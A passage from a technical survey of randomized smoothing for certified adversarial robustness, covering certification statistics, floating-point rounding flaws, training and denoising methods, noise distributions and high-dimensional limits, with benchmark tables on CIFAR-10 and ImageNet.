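| Sun and colleagues | 0.760 | 59.3% | 49.6% | 38.9% | 29.0% |

The modified method has the highest ACR and the lowest accuracy at r = 0. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that the gains at large radii are real, but ACR alone doesn't show the accompanying loss of accuracy at r = 0. In their ablation at σ = 0.5, discarding hard images without the other two changes left accuracy at r = 0 almost unchanged, at 68.4%, and improved it at every larger radius in the table. Most of the lost accuracy came from the search for harmful noise, especially when combined with extra sampling of easy images.

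Sun and colleagues propose two replacements for ACR. When the number of samples is fixed, researchers can report the best certified accuracy at each radius over all noise levels. When the number varies, they can use many samples to estimate the top class's share of predictions for each test image, then report the distribution of these shares. If one classifier has more images than another above every share from 50% to 100%, it is better for any number of samples.

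### Rounding errors

The certificate's proof assumes exact arithmetic, but a computer rounds the sum of a pixel value and a noise value. In *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic*, Voráček and Hein (2022) built classifiers that exploit this rounding. One takes a single number x and returns class 1 if the computed value of (x − a) + a equals x, where a is a fixed number. The equality always holds in exact arithmetic, but on a computer it holds for almost every noisy copy of a and only 46% of the noisy copies of 0.

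With a = 210/255, σ = 0.5 and 100,000 noisy copies, the standard procedure certifies a radius of 1.26 around a, even with a looser bound than Clopper–Pearson. Yet the smoothed classifier returns the other class at 0, which is only 0.82 away. The proof depends on the overlap between the distributions of noisy copies of two nearby inputs. After rounding, some pixel values can be reached from only one of the two inputs. Over thousands of pixels, almost no noisy image could have come from both, so a classifier can identify which input produced it.

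Voráček and Hein used the same trick on images. They divided the CIFAR-10 classes into two groups and constructed a classifier with 100% certified accuracy at radius 3 on 1,000 test images, although each image has an adversarial example within distance 1. They warn that a dishonest company could use such a classifier to pass a robustness audit on a known test set.

Their repair is to sample rounded noisy pixel values directly, using random integers and precomputed probabilities. This is equivalent to adding exact Gaussian noise and then rounding each value to the nearest brightness step. The theorem still applies because it allows any base classifier, including one that begins by rounding its input. This restores the original guarantee for images, provided the computer has a source of fair random bits.

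On CIFAR-10, the repair increased certification time from 9.82 to 9.87 seconds per image when all images shared one set of noise samples, and to 31.70 seconds with fresh noise for each image. Sharing the samples leaves each certificate's failure probability at α, but the failures are no longer independent. In tests on 500 images, certified accuracy changed by at most 0.4 percentage points, so Voráček and Hein found no sign that rounding had distorted the results of ordinary networks.

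Other certificates have similar gaps. *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) describes rounding attacks that found adversarial examples inside the certified radii of linear classifiers and of a network checked by a prominent verifier. Its proposed defence uses interval arithmetic to track the possible rounding error.

### Fewer samples with the same guarantee

Many applications only require checking whether an input is robust at one chosen radius. A few hundred samples may be enough for this, so always drawing 100,000 is often wasteful. However, stopping early whenever the result looks good would invalidate the bound. Adding samples after an inconclusive test would also invalidate it, because the first test has already used up the allowed failure probability.

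Voráček (2024), in *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness*, solves this with confidence sequences. A confidence sequence updates the interval as votes arrive, and with probability at least 1 − α every interval contains the true share, so the user can stop at any time. One version updates the interval only after 2, 4, 8, 16 votes and so on, and gives the k-th update a failure probability of α/(k(k + 1)), so that the probabilities add up to α.

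Another version places a hypothetical bet on each vote, at odds that would be fair if the true share were q. If the true share is q, the bets make no profit on average, and the chance that they ever multiply the initial stake by 1/α is at most α. The method can therefore rule out q at α = 0.001 once the stake has grown 1,000-fold. The same betting strategy works for every q at once, so the method needs little computation.

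The table shows the average number of noisy copies needed to decide whether a CIFAR-10 image is certifiably robust at a given radius. It compares these averages with those of an earlier adaptive method by Horváth and colleagues, which tries up to four fixed sample sizes in turn.

| Method | r = 0.5 | r = 1.25 | r = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four fixed sizes | 1,976 | 3,593 | 4,623 |
| Doubling updates | 635 | 2,557 | 2,670 |
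| Betting | 531 | 2,169 | 2,130 |

The guarantee for each input is the same as CERTIFY's. The saving applies only to yes-or-no questions. Narrowing the interval for the share to a width of 0.01 still took about 200,000 copies.

Voráček also improves the fixed-sample bound. The Clopper–Pearson bound fails less often than α allows because the vote count is a whole number. Randomising the bound makes the failure probability exactly α, which gives slightly larger radii. With 100,000 unanimous votes, the certified radius rises from 3.81σ to a median of 3.84σ.

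### Faster methods with weaker guarantees

Some faster methods replace the noisy copies with a model of how the network would classify them. *Accelerated Smoothing* (2024) trains a second network to predict the vote counts. The predicted radius was larger than the sampled one for 19% to 23% of its test images. Nothing limits the size of such errors, so the predicted radius is an estimate and not a certificate.

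In *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026) approximate the network near the input by a linear function. Gaussian noise on the input then produces approximately Gaussian logits, which they convert into a Dirichlet distribution over class probabilities. They draw 100,000 samples from this distribution, which is much faster than running the network 100,000 times, and apply the Clopper–Pearson bound to the results. The time per image fell from 9.8 to 0.7 seconds on CIFAR-10 and from 123.5 to 10.8 seconds on ImageNet. On a low-power Raspberry Pi computer, a small network took 1.4 seconds instead of 691.

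The confidence bound covers only the sampling from the Dirichlet distribution, not the difference between that distribution and the network's real votes. Lin and colleagues nevertheless describe the certificates as formally valid. Their theorem about the approximation assumes that the logits vary little under the noise, contains an unspecified constant, and leaves out the error from treating the network as linear.

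Certifying a radius of 0.5 at σ = 0.5 requires the top class to have at least 84% of the vote. In the paper's own results for a CIFAR-10 network trained without noise, the new method certified this radius with the correct class for 81.1% of test images. Direct sampling from a network trained in the same way certified it for 0.8%. The new method's claimed lower bound on the vote share is therefore false for about 80% of the images, and the certified radius formula does not apply to them.

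*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* proposes ProxC, a method with an explicitly weaker guarantee. ProxC approves or rejects a prediction with a test that takes little compute, such as whether the network's highest score on one noisy copy exceeds a threshold. It sets the threshold using a set of unlabelled examples. It guarantees that, on average over future inputs, an attack both changes the prediction and gets it approved in at most a fraction α of cases.

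The simplest calibration that allows for the attack requires the false-approval rate on noisy calibration inputs to be low enough that no change of length r can raise it above α. The rate must then be at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(α) − r/σ), which follows from the bound on how fast a vote share can change. For α = 5%, r = 0.14 and σ = 0.5, this limit is 2.7%.

With those settings on ImageNet, randomised smoothing certified 70.1% of images, using 50 passes through the network to choose the class and 1,950 to certify it. ProxC approved 56.1% with the same 50 passes and one more. Running the full certificate only on the images that ProxC rejected raised the total approved to 72.4%, with an average of 829 passes per image.

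The 5% is a share of all inputs, so if 56.1% are approved, up to 8.9% of the approved predictions could be false approvals. The guarantee does not apply to a particular image or class, where the rate may be much higher. It assumes that the original images come from the same distribution as the calibration set, so it protects against an attacker who alters typical images, but not against one who can also choose which images to alter.

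## Training a classifier to be smoothed

Randomised smoothing works with any base classifier, but an ordinary network usually gives poor certificates because it was not trained on images as noisy as the copies it must classify. Using uniform noise on CIFAR-10, Lin and colleagues found that a network trained on clean images had a certified accuracy of 10.2% at an l1 radius of 0.5, about the rate of random guessing. Training on noisy images raised this to 69.8%.

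### The average loss and the loss of the average

Noise-augmented training draws m noisy copies of each example and minimises their average cross-entropy loss,

(1/m) Σ −log F_y(x + δᵢ),

where F_y is the probability that the network assigns to the correct class y, and each δᵢ is Gaussian with standard deviation σ. For any m, the expected value of this loss over the training set is the vicinal risk with a Gaussian kernel.

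The smoothed classifier combines the copies before it gives an answer. If it averages probabilities, the correct class receives G_y(x) = E[F_y(x + δ)], and the loss of the smoothed classifier is −log G_y(x). This is never larger than the average loss, by Jensen's inequality. The proof uses the fact that the curve −log p lies above all of its tangent lines. Taking the tangent at q = G_y(x) gives

−log F_y(x + δ) ≥ −log q − (F_y(x + δ) − q)/q.

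Now average both sides over the noise. The last term vanishes because q is the average of F_y, which leaves

E[−log F_y(x + δ)] ≥ −log E[F_y(x + δ)].

Suppose a network gives the correct class a probability of 0.9 on three quarters of the noisy copies and 0.1 on the rest. The average loss is 0.65, while the averaged probability is 0.7, which has a loss of 0.36. The difference of 0.30 is the Jensen gap. A second network that gives the correct class 0.7 on every copy has a loss of 0.36 by both measures. The second network therefore has a lower loss under noise-augmented training, although the averaged predictions are identical.

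*Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues, 2025) uses the same inequality to explain why noisy training helps. The average loss is an upper bound on the loss of the smoothed classifier, so reducing the average loss lowers that bound.

Certification creates a further mismatch because it counts votes regardless of confidence. With two classes, the first network classifies 75% of the copies correctly, which gives a radius of 0.67σ, while the second classifies them all correctly, which gives an infinite radius. A lower loss doesn't always mean a larger radius. A network that assigns the correct class a probability of 0.51 on every copy has a loss of 0.67 and a unanimous vote. One that assigns it 0.99 on 80% of the copies and 0.3 on the rest has an average loss of only 0.25, but its radius is smaller because the correct class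 gets 80% of the votes.

A very low average loss guarantees that the network classifies most noisy copies correctly. If the network misclassifies a copy, F_y is at most one half there, so the loss on that copy is at least log 2, or about 0.69. The share of wrong votes is therefore at most the average loss divided by log 2. An average loss of 0.1 guarantees the correct class 85.6% of the vote and a radius of 1.06σ, while an average loss of 0.65 guarantees it only 6% of the vote.

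### When noisy training gives no benefit

Pal and Sulam prove that noise-augmented training can make a smoothed classifier less accurate. They consider a two-class problem in which the base classifier is optimal for data with noise of size α and is then smoothed with noise of size β. For any distribution with bounded support, they derive an upper bound on how far the smoothed classifier's error rate exceeds that of the Bayes classifier. The bound grows with both α and β, which suggests that training without noise (α = 0) is safest.

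Whether training noise helps depends on the interference distance, which is, informally, the average distance between the separate regions of one class, relative to the size of the input space. Training noise of any size increases the smoothed classifier's error for one family of distributions with a large interference distance, but some combinations of α and β reduce the error for another family with a small interference distance.

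To see how the harm arises, suppose class B occupies two intervals of width 0.75, far apart on a line with uniform data density, and class A occupies the rest. Smoothing a perfect classifier with noise of σ = 0.5 narrows each interval to about 0.47. A base classifier trained with the same noise already returns B only on these narrower intervals. Smoothing it then eliminates class B, because even at the centre of an interval only 36% of the noisy copies are labelled B. In the earlier example, where the gap between the two B intervals was narrow, noisy training filled the gap, and the wider region survived smoothing.

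Pal and Sulam's experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10 suggest that real images have a small interference distance, so training with noise helps. They also found that training and smoothing with different noise levels can work better than the usual practice of using the same level for both.

The theorems concern only accuracy at radius zero, and they assume that the base classifier is optimal throughout the input space. A real network trained on clean images does not meet this assumption, because noisy images lie far from the originals, in regions the training data do not cover. This lack of coverage is probably a more important reason to train with noise than the geometry of the classes.

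### Attacking the smoothed classifier

SmoothAdv, the method of Salman and colleagues, applies adversarial training to the smoothed classifier. For each training example, it searches for the input x′ within an l2 distance ρ of x that maximises

−log E[F_y(x′ + δ)].

It then trains the network on noisy copies of x′ with the original label. Cohen and colleagues had suggested an attack with the logarithm inside the average, but it was not effective, and the Jensen gap helps to explain why. In the example above, lowering F_y from 0.1 to 0.0001 on the worst quarter of the copies raises the average loss from 0.65 to 2.38, but raises the loss of the averaged prediction only from 0.36 to 0.39. An attack that maximises the average loss can therefore appear successful while barely affecting the smoothed classifier.

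In training, SmoothAdv estimates the average from one to eight noisy copies, and reuses the same noise at every step of the attack. With one copy the two objectives are identical, so only larger samples benefit from the distinction. Salman and colleagues also tried an estimate based on the identity

∇G_y(x′) = E[(δ/σ²) F_y(x′ + δ)].

This method needs no gradients from the network and can attack the majority vote directly, but the attack was weak, probably because the estimates varied too much.

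SmoothAdv removes the Jensen gap only from the attack. The training step still minimises the average loss over noisy copies, and certification is still based on vote counts. Even so, certified accuracy improved substantially. The table shows the best CIFAR-10 result at each radius. The last row adds pre-training and semi-supervised learning, which both use extra data.

| Training | r = 0.25 | r = 0.5 | r = 1.0 | r = 2.0 |
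|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise (Cohen and colleagues) | 61% | 43% | 22% | 7% |
| SmoothAdv | 73% | 58% | 38% | 18% |
| SmoothAdv with extra data | 81% | 63% | 37% | 18% |

At radius 2.0, SmoothAdv did better than a classifier that always predicts "cat". Extra data helped only at small radii. On ImageNet, SmoothAdv raised certified accuracy from 49% to 56% at radius 0.5 and from 19% to 28% at radius 2.0. Ordinary adversarial training of the base network gave noticeably worse certificates, because it does not optimise the network's behaviour under noise.

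### Training for a larger radius or a steadier vote

MACER, which Zhai and colleagues introduced in 2020, trains the smoothed classifier to maximise its certified radius and needs no attack. Vote counts have no useful gradient, so the method needs a smooth substitute. Replacing the vote shares in the radius formula with averaged probabilities gives

(σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(G_y) − Φ⁻¹(G_b)),

where b is the strongest wrong class. Like the certified radius itself, this quantity rises most steeply where the classifier is already confident.

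Consistency regularisation, introduced by Jeong and Shin in 2020, encourages the network to give similar outputs for all noisy copies of an input. Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025), in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, write the penalty as

λ E[KL(G(x) ‖ F(x + δ))] + η H(G(x)).

The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL measures how far the output for one copy is from the average output. The entropy H is largest when all classes are equally probable, so the second term favours a clear winner. The constants λ and η set the strength of each term. Expanding the first expectation gives

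Σ_k G_k (E[−log F_k(x + δ)] + log G_k).

The bracket is the Jensen gap for class k, so the first term penalises the average of these gaps, weighted by the predicted probability of each class. In the two-class example, this average is 0.37 for the network that alternates between 0.9 and 0.1, and zero for the one that always returns 0.7. Sun, Mao and Vechev chose this method for their system because it was the fastest of the specialised methods and still competitive.

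SmoothMix (Jeong and colleagues, 2021) generates an adversarial example from a clean input and blends the two, as in mixup. Training minimises the loss on these blends together with the usual loss on noisy copies of the input. This is meant to calibrate the confidence of the smoothed classifier.

The table shows Sun and colleagues' comparison of these methods by certified accuracy on CIFAR-10, all at σ = 1. CAT-RS (2023) applies different losses to easy and hard examples.

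| Training | r = 0 | r = 0.5 | r = 1.0 | r = 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 51.5% | 36.5% | 23.8% | 6.0% |
| MACER | 39.5% | 34.6% | 28.9% | 18.6% |
| SmoothAdv | 43.7% | 36.9% | 30.5% | 18.4% |
| Consistency | 45.7% | 37.8% | 30.0% | 16.6% |
| SmoothMix | 42.4% | 36.7% | 30.0% | 18.6% |
| CAT-RS | 43.2% | 37.2% | 31.0% | 19.3% |

Compared with plain noise training, all five specialised methods roughly tripled certified accuracy at radius 2.0 but lost 6 to 12 percentage points at radius zero. The differences between the methods were much smaller than their shared advantage at large radii. The pattern was similar at σ = 0.25, where they gained 8 to 16 points at radius 0.75 and lost 3 to 8 points at radius zero.

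Sun and colleagues traced the losses to the hard examples, where less than half of the vote is correct. They used the average size of each example's gradient to measure how strongly it affects the network's weights. Under plain noise training, easy examples had 0.45 times the effect of hard ones. The ratio was about 1 for SmoothAdv and SmoothMix, and 4.28 for CAT-RS. Hard examples received fewer correct votes under the specialised methods than under noise training. Sun and colleagues warn that a face recognition system trained this way could have a high average radius while failing on some difficult faces.

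### Ensembles and flatter networks

Averaging several networks also makes the vote steadier. Horváth, Müller and colleagues (2021), in *Boosting Randomized Smoothing with Variance Reduced Classifiers*, average the logits of k networks that differ only in the random seed used for training. The vote depends on the margin between the top class and its rivals, and this margin varies with the noise. If the correlation between the networks' responses to the noise is ζ, averaging multiplies the variance of the margin by

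(1 + ζ(k − 1))/k.

As k grows, this factor approaches ζ, so ensembles of very similar networks gain little. With ζ = 0.5 and k = 10, the factor is 0.55. Suppose there are two classes and a single network's margin is Gaussian with mean and standard deviation both equal to 1. The correct class then wins 84% of the vote, which gives a certified radius of σ. The ensemble's margin has the same mean but a standard deviation of 0.74, which raises the vote to 91% and the radius to 1.35σ. Drawing more noisy copies for a single network would only estimate the 84% more precisely. If the mean margin is negative, however, the ensemble is wrong more often than a single network.

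Ensembles of 3 to 10 networks had an average certified radius 5% to 21% larger than their best member's. They also multiply the computation for each noisy copy, so Horváth and colleagues run a few members first and the rest only if those disagree. Their adaptive sampling also made certification up to 55 times faster when the user needed to check only one fixed radius.

A smaller local Lipschitz constant L in the base network also reduces the variation. Delattre and colleagues, whose variance bound σ²L² appeared earlier, describe noisy training and SmoothAdv as ways to lower L without imposing a strict limit that could reduce accuracy. They also replace the vote with scores that vary less under noise. This reduces sampling error but can narrow the gap between the classes, which they call the Lipschitz-variance-margin trade-off.

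Suppose the correct class has a score of 0.9 on 90% of the copies and 0.2 on the rest. Counting votes gives it 0.90, and averaging scores gives it 0.83. With 1,000 copies and α = 0.001, the Bernstein margin is 0.055 for the votes and 0.044 for the scores. Averaging therefore lowers the estimate by 0.07 but the margin by only 0.011, so the function that converts logits to scores needs to suit the network. Delattre and colleagues report better certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet when they choose among such functions, even for networks they did not retrain.

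*LipNeXt* (2026) builds a Lipschitz limit into the network instead of using smoothing, and scales such networks to billions of parameters. It argues that smoothing is unsuitable for security-critical uses because a certificate has a small chance of being false, and that reducing this chance would require even more samples.

Dhar, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity*, combine slope limits with random noise inside the network. They prove that each block has a Lipschitz constant of at most 2, then state that a stack of blocks has the same limit. This does not follow, because Lipschitz constants multiply when blocks are stacked, so two blocks could reach 4. Their ImageNet comparison also appears to list the results of Cohen and colleagues at half the correct radii. For example, it gives ordinary smoothing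 a certified accuracy of 0% at radius 0.5 and σ = 0.25, where Cohen and colleagues reported 49%.

### Denoising before classification

Denoised smoothing avoids training a classifier on noise. It first removes the noise from each copy with a second network, then gives the result to an ordinary classifier:

f(x + δ) = classifier(denoiser(x + δ)).

The certificate remains valid because the denoiser counts as part of the base classifier. Salman and coauthors introduced the method in 2020 with denoisers trained for this purpose. Training the denoiser to preserve the classifier's predictions worked better than training it to reproduce the original pixels. On ImageNet, the method certified 33% of images at radius 0.5, compared with 49% for plain noise training.

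Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, replaced the special denoiser with a diffusion model, an image generator that learns to remove Gaussian noise. A diffusion model expects inputs of the form

√a · x + √(1 − a) · noise,

where the noise has standard deviation 1 and a depends on the time step. Smoothing instead produces x + δ, with noise of standard deviation σ. Multiplying this by √a gives the right form if σ² = (1 − a)/a. For σ = 0.5, a is 0.8, so the method multiplies the noisy image by 0.89 and runs the diffusion model at the matching time step. Many diffusion models use pixel values from −1 to 1. A radius computed on that scale must be halved to compare it with results for pixel values from 0 to 1.

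Diffusion models normally remove noise over many steps. Carlini and colleagues instead use the model's first estimate of the clean image, which requires a single pass. Classifiers were more accurate on these one-step images than on fully denoised ones. Carlini and colleagues suggest that each additional step adds fresh noise, which destroys information about the original, and that the model then fills in details that may belong to another class.

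On ImageNet, a diffusion model with 552 million parameters and a classifier with 305 million, neither retrained, reached a certified accuracy of 71.1% at radius 0.5, 14 percentage points above the previous best. The combination fell behind at large radii, with 13.1% at radius 3.0 compared with 23.4% for the best earlier method. On CIFAR-10, a diffusion model with 50 million parameters and a classifier with 87 million reached 63.0% at radius 0.5, or 65.5% after fine-tuning the classifier on denoised images. The classifiers were trained on extra data, which most of the earlier methods did not use.

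Hedayatnia and colleagues later ran a test on 500 CIFAR-10 images that indicates how much the large classifier contributed. They used the 110-layer network architecture that Cohen and colleagues had trained on noise.

| Training of the 110-layer classifier | r = 0.25 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.75 | r = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy images, no denoiser (Cohen and colleagues) | 61.0% | 43.0% | 32.0% | 22.0% |
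| Clean images, diffusion denoiser | 61.4% | 45.2% | 30.6% | 23.0% |
| Fine-tuned on denoised images | 69.6% | 57.0% | 48.8% | 42.8% |
| Fine-tuned on worst-case denoised images | 69.6% | 62.8% | 54.6% | 46.6% |

Without fine-tuning, the diffusion model only matched plain noise training, so its advantage in the original CIFAR-10 results seems to depend largely on the stronger classifier. Comparisons between papers need care, though, because at radius 1.0 the small network fine-tuned on denoised images did better than Carlini and colleagues' much larger network (42.8% against 35.5%), for unclear reasons.

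The last row of the table is the method of Hedayatnia and colleagues. The one-step estimate equals

x + σ(ε − ε̂),

where ε is the true noise, scaled to standard deviation 1, and ε̂ is the diffusion model's estimate of it. Errors in ε̂ therefore shift the image away from those on which the classifier was trained. For each training image, the method draws random noise and changes it in the direction that most increases the classifier's loss after denoising. The classifier then trains on the result. Certification still uses ordinary Gaussian noise, so the guarantee is unaffected.

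Other successors use more computation on each noisy copy. DensePure runs the full denoising process several times with different random seeds and takes a vote. This is slow, because even one-step denoising takes far longer than classification. *DiffSmooth* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports that denoising 10,000 copies of an ImageNet image in one step took 553 seconds, while classifying them with a 50-layer network took 11 seconds. Its method therefore denoises each copy once, makes several versions of the result by adding smaller amounts of noise, and averages a noise-trained classifier's outputs on them.

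DiffSmooth raised the best certified accuracy in its CIFAR-10 comparison from 42.8% to 59.2% at radius 0.5 and from 39.4% to 43.6% at radius 1.0. For ImageNet, the paper reports 48.2% at radius 1.0 and 53.0% at radius 1.5. The two ImageNet figures cannot both be right, because any image certified at radius 1.5 is also certified at radius 1.0.

*Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) guides the denoising over 20 steps. Taking five votes per noisy copy instead of one increased its certified accuracy but reduced clean accuracy. The paper attributes the increase to easy images, where repeated voting makes the correct class more dominant.

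### Current certified accuracy

The table gives the best certified accuracy at each l2 radius, so one row may combine classifiers with different noise levels. The 2019 and 2021 rows give historical context.

| Method | Base classifier | CIFAR-10, r = 0.5 | CIFAR-10, r = 1.0 | ImageNet, r = 0.5 | ImageNet, r = 1.0 | ImageNet, r = 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues, 2019 (history) | Single noise-trained network | 43% | 22% | 49% | 37% | 19% |
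| Horváth and colleagues, 2021 (history) | Ensemble | 60.4% | 38.8% | 57.0% | 44.6% | 28.6% |
| Carlini and colleagues, 2022 | 87 million parameters (CIFAR-10, fine-tuned) or 305 million (ImageNet), plus denoiser; extra data | 65.5% | 35.5% | 71.1% | 54.3% | 29.5% |
| Hedayatnia and colleagues, 2025 | 110 layers (CIFAR-10) or 87 million parameters (ImageNet, pretrained), plus denoiser | 62.8% | 46.6% | 74% | 64% | 40% |

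The 2025 ImageNet figures come from only 100 images, so the 64% has a standard error of almost 5 percentage points. On the same images, plain fine-tuning of the same classifier certified 68% at radius 0.5, 59% at 1.0 and 39% at 2.0. The worst-case training therefore certified six more images at radius 0.5, five more at 1.0 and one more at 2.0.

A single system used at every radius scores lower. Sun, Mao and Vechev built one that chooses the noise level for each input. It certified 60.6% of ImageNet images at radius 0.5, 48.0% at 1.0 and 17.0% at 2.0.

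## Noise distributions and the limits they set

With Gaussian noise, the set of perturbations that can be certified from the vote shares is exactly an l2 ball. Other noise distributions give certified sets of other shapes, so the best noise depends on the norm that bounds the attacker's perturbations.

### Matching the noise to the norm

Yang, Duan and colleagues, in *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes*, extend the slope argument of Salman and colleagues to any noise distribution. Suppose the top class has a share ρ of the vote, which leaves 1 − ρ for all the others together. Let s(p) be the fastest rate, per unit of distance, at which a share of p can grow. The prediction cannot change before the other classes' share has risen from 1 − ρ to ½, so the certified radius is at least

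R = ∫ dp / s(p), for p from 1 − ρ to ½.

If a classifier predicts a class with probability ρ under Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, the certified l2 radius is σΦ⁻¹(ρ). If the noise is instead uniform between −λ and λ in every input value, the noisy copies fill a box, and shifting the input by δ moves at most a fraction ‖δ‖₁/(2λ) of the box outside its old position. The class probability therefore changes by at most 1/(2λ) per unit of l1 distance, and the certified l1 radius is 2λ(ρ − ½). Laplace noise, with density proportional to exp(−|t|/λ) for each value, certifies an l1 radius of −λ log(2(1 − ρ)).

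The table compares l1 radii when each kernel has a standard deviation of 0.5.

| Share of the top class | Uniform | Gaussian | Laplace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0.08 |
| 90% | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| 99% | 0.85 | 1.16 | 1.38 |
| 99.9% | 0.86 | 1.55 | 2.20 |

Uniform noise is best for close votes but worst for nearly unanimous ones, because its radius can never exceed λ. Yang and colleagues trained networks at several noise levels and reported the best certified accuracy at each l1 radius. Uniform noise did better than Laplace noise at every radius they tested.

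| Data set and noise | r = 0.5 | r = 1.0 | r = 2.0 | r = 4.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, uniform | 70% | 59% | 43% | 18% |
| CIFAR-10, Laplace | 61% | 39% | 16% | 3% |
| ImageNet, uniform | 55% | 49% | 42% | 25% |
| ImageNet, Laplace | 48% | 40% | 26% | 14% |

### Wulff crystals

Noise spread uniformly over a box defends against an l1 attacker better than noise spread over an l1 ball, as a calculation in two dimensions shows. Suppose the noise is uniform over a shape of area 1, and the shape is shifted slightly along one axis. The area that moves outside the original shape equals the length of the shift times the shape's width perpendicular to the shift. This width is 1 for a square with sides parallel to the axes, 1.13 for a disc and 1.41 for a diamond, which is the l1 ball. An l1 attacker does the most damage by moving along an axis, so the square loses the least area in the worst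 case.

The general answer is the Wulff crystal, the shape that minimises a crystal's surface energy for a given volume, which George Wulff described in 1901. Yang and colleagues prove that, for the l1, l2 and l∞ norms, the corresponding Wulff crystal minimises the worst loss of volume under a small shift. It is a cube for l1 and a ball for l2. For l∞ it is a rhombus in two dimensions, a rhombic dodecahedron in three, and a very complicated polytope in higher dimensions.

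The result extends to noise that isn't uniform. Among well-behaved symmetric densities whose level sets have the same volumes, the one with crystal-shaped level sets gives the largest radius when the top class barely has a majority. The theorem does not cover clear majorities, where the last rows of the paper's first table show that the order can reverse. For l2, the other ball-shaped distributions tested did about as well as the Gaussian but no better. The l∞ crystal is hard to sample from, but a ball approximates it, and ball-shaped noise did better against l∞ changes than noise shaped like a cube or an l1 ball.

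### Discrete inputs and training labels

Gaussian noise is unsuitable for inputs such as categories, where a small displacement has no meaning. Lee and coauthors (2019) instead keep each value with a fixed probability and otherwise replace it with a different possible value at random. The certified radius is then measured by the number of values changed.

The same noise can protect the labels in a training set. Rosenfeld, Winston and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing*, treat training and prediction together as one base classifier whose input is the list of training labels. They consider an attacker who secretly changes some labels, for example by marking spam as legitimate email. The defence flips each of the two-class labels with probability q, trains a classifier on the result, and takes a vote over all possible flips. If the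 winning class has a share p of this vote, the prediction stays the same for any r changed labels as long as

r ≤ log(4p(1 − p)) / (2(1 − 2q) log(q/(1 − q))).

The formula is not tight because it comes from the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions of noisy labels, which is r(1 − 2q) log((1 − q)/q). At q = 20%, it certifies no changed labels when p is 90% and one when p is 99%, while an exact worst-case calculation certifies one and two, respectively. If p is 90% and the attacker changes one label, that label keeps its original value in 80% of the noisy training sets before the attack and in 20% afterwards. The worst possible classifier returns the winning class on all of these sets and on half of the rest, so the class's share falls from 90% to 20% + 40% = 60%, which is still a majority. Rosenfeld and colleagues found that the exact method generally certifies about twice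 as many changed labels.

Training thousands of networks for every vote would be impractical, so the method fits a least-squares classifier on fixed features. The classifier's output is a weighted sum of the training labels, and the Chernoff inequality bounds the probability that random flips push this sum across the threshold. This bound requires no sampling, so the certificate has no failure probability.

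They tested the method on 25,000 film reviews, labelled positive or negative, with each review represented by the average of its word vectors. Accuracy without an attack was 79.1% at q = 1% and 79.0% at q = 10%, but more changed labels could be certified at smaller noise levels. On Dogfish, a set of 1,800 training photographs of dogs and fish, an attacker could change an undefended classifier's prediction on more than 99% of test images with at most 23 label changes per image. With q = 0.01%, the smoothed classifier was provably correct on 81.3% of test images under the same number of changes. According to the formula, this guarantee requires the losing class to have less than 10⁻¹⁸⁴ of the vote, which sampling could not establish.

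The guarantee assumes that the features do not depend on labels the attacker could change. Rosenfeld and colleagues used features from networks trained on other classes or without labels. Rose and Oprea, whose divergence bounds cover random subsets of the training set, set separate limits on how many examples the attacker can alter, how much each input or label can change, and how much the test input can change.

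### Why l∞ certificates weaken in high dimensions

An attacker who may change each of d input values by up to r can make a change with an l2 norm as large as r√d. A certified l2 radius of R therefore guarantees an l∞ radius of only R/√d. For a CIFAR-10 image, an l2 radius of 0.64 guarantees an l∞ radius of 2.9 brightness steps out of 255. For an ImageNet image with 224 × 224 pixels, an l2 radius of 1 guarantees only 0.66 of a step, less than the smallest change an 8-bit image can record.

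Another kernel might avoid this loss, but Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, rule out symmetric, continuous noise that is independent and identically distributed across the input values. Their proof uses a classifier that looks only at the sum of the values. Independent noise partly cancels, so the noise in the sum has a standard deviation of σ√d. An attacker who raises every value by r raises the sum by rd, so the attacker's advantage over the noise grows as √d. With two classes, Chebyshev's inequality then gives

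r ≤ σ / √(2d(1 − p_A)).

At σ = 0.5 and a vote share of 90%, no such noise can certify an l∞ radius of more than 5.1 brightness steps on CIFAR-10, and the Gaussian certifies 2.9. Uniform noise, the best choice for l1, certifies an l∞ radius below 2λ/d, or 0.14 of a step at the same standard deviation, because a box shifted in every coordinate at once hardly overlaps the original.

A limit also applies to noise that is correlated between pixels. Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020) prove in *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images* that, for a given gap between the top two classes, any noise that guarantees an l∞ radius of r for all base classifiers must have a variance of order dr² in 99% of the pixels. They conclude that, because pixel values have a fixed range, the noise must overwhelm the image once d is large enough.

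Yang and colleagues object that large noise is only indirect evidence of failure, and they add an explicit accuracy condition. They call a kernel useful if it satisfies two requirements:

- Robustness: if a class has a share of at least ½ + Lr at x, it keeps at least ½ at every input within distance r.
- Accuracy: for any two inputs at distance 1 or more, some base classifier has vote shares that differ by more than a constant ℓ.

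For l∞ and any additive noise, L/ℓ is at least of order min(1/r, √d). Therefore, once r reaches the order of 1/√d, the lead required for a certificate is as large as the differences that remain after the noise is added. No kernel can improve on Gaussian noise by more than a constant factor.

The accuracy condition is the weakest premise. Two images that differ only in one pixel, black in one and white in the other, are at an l∞ distance of 1, but a classifier doesn't need to tell them apart. Yang and colleagues consider the condition mild because noise that violates it erases all information along some direction. But in a high-resolution image, losing one pixel matters little if its neighbours carry the same information.

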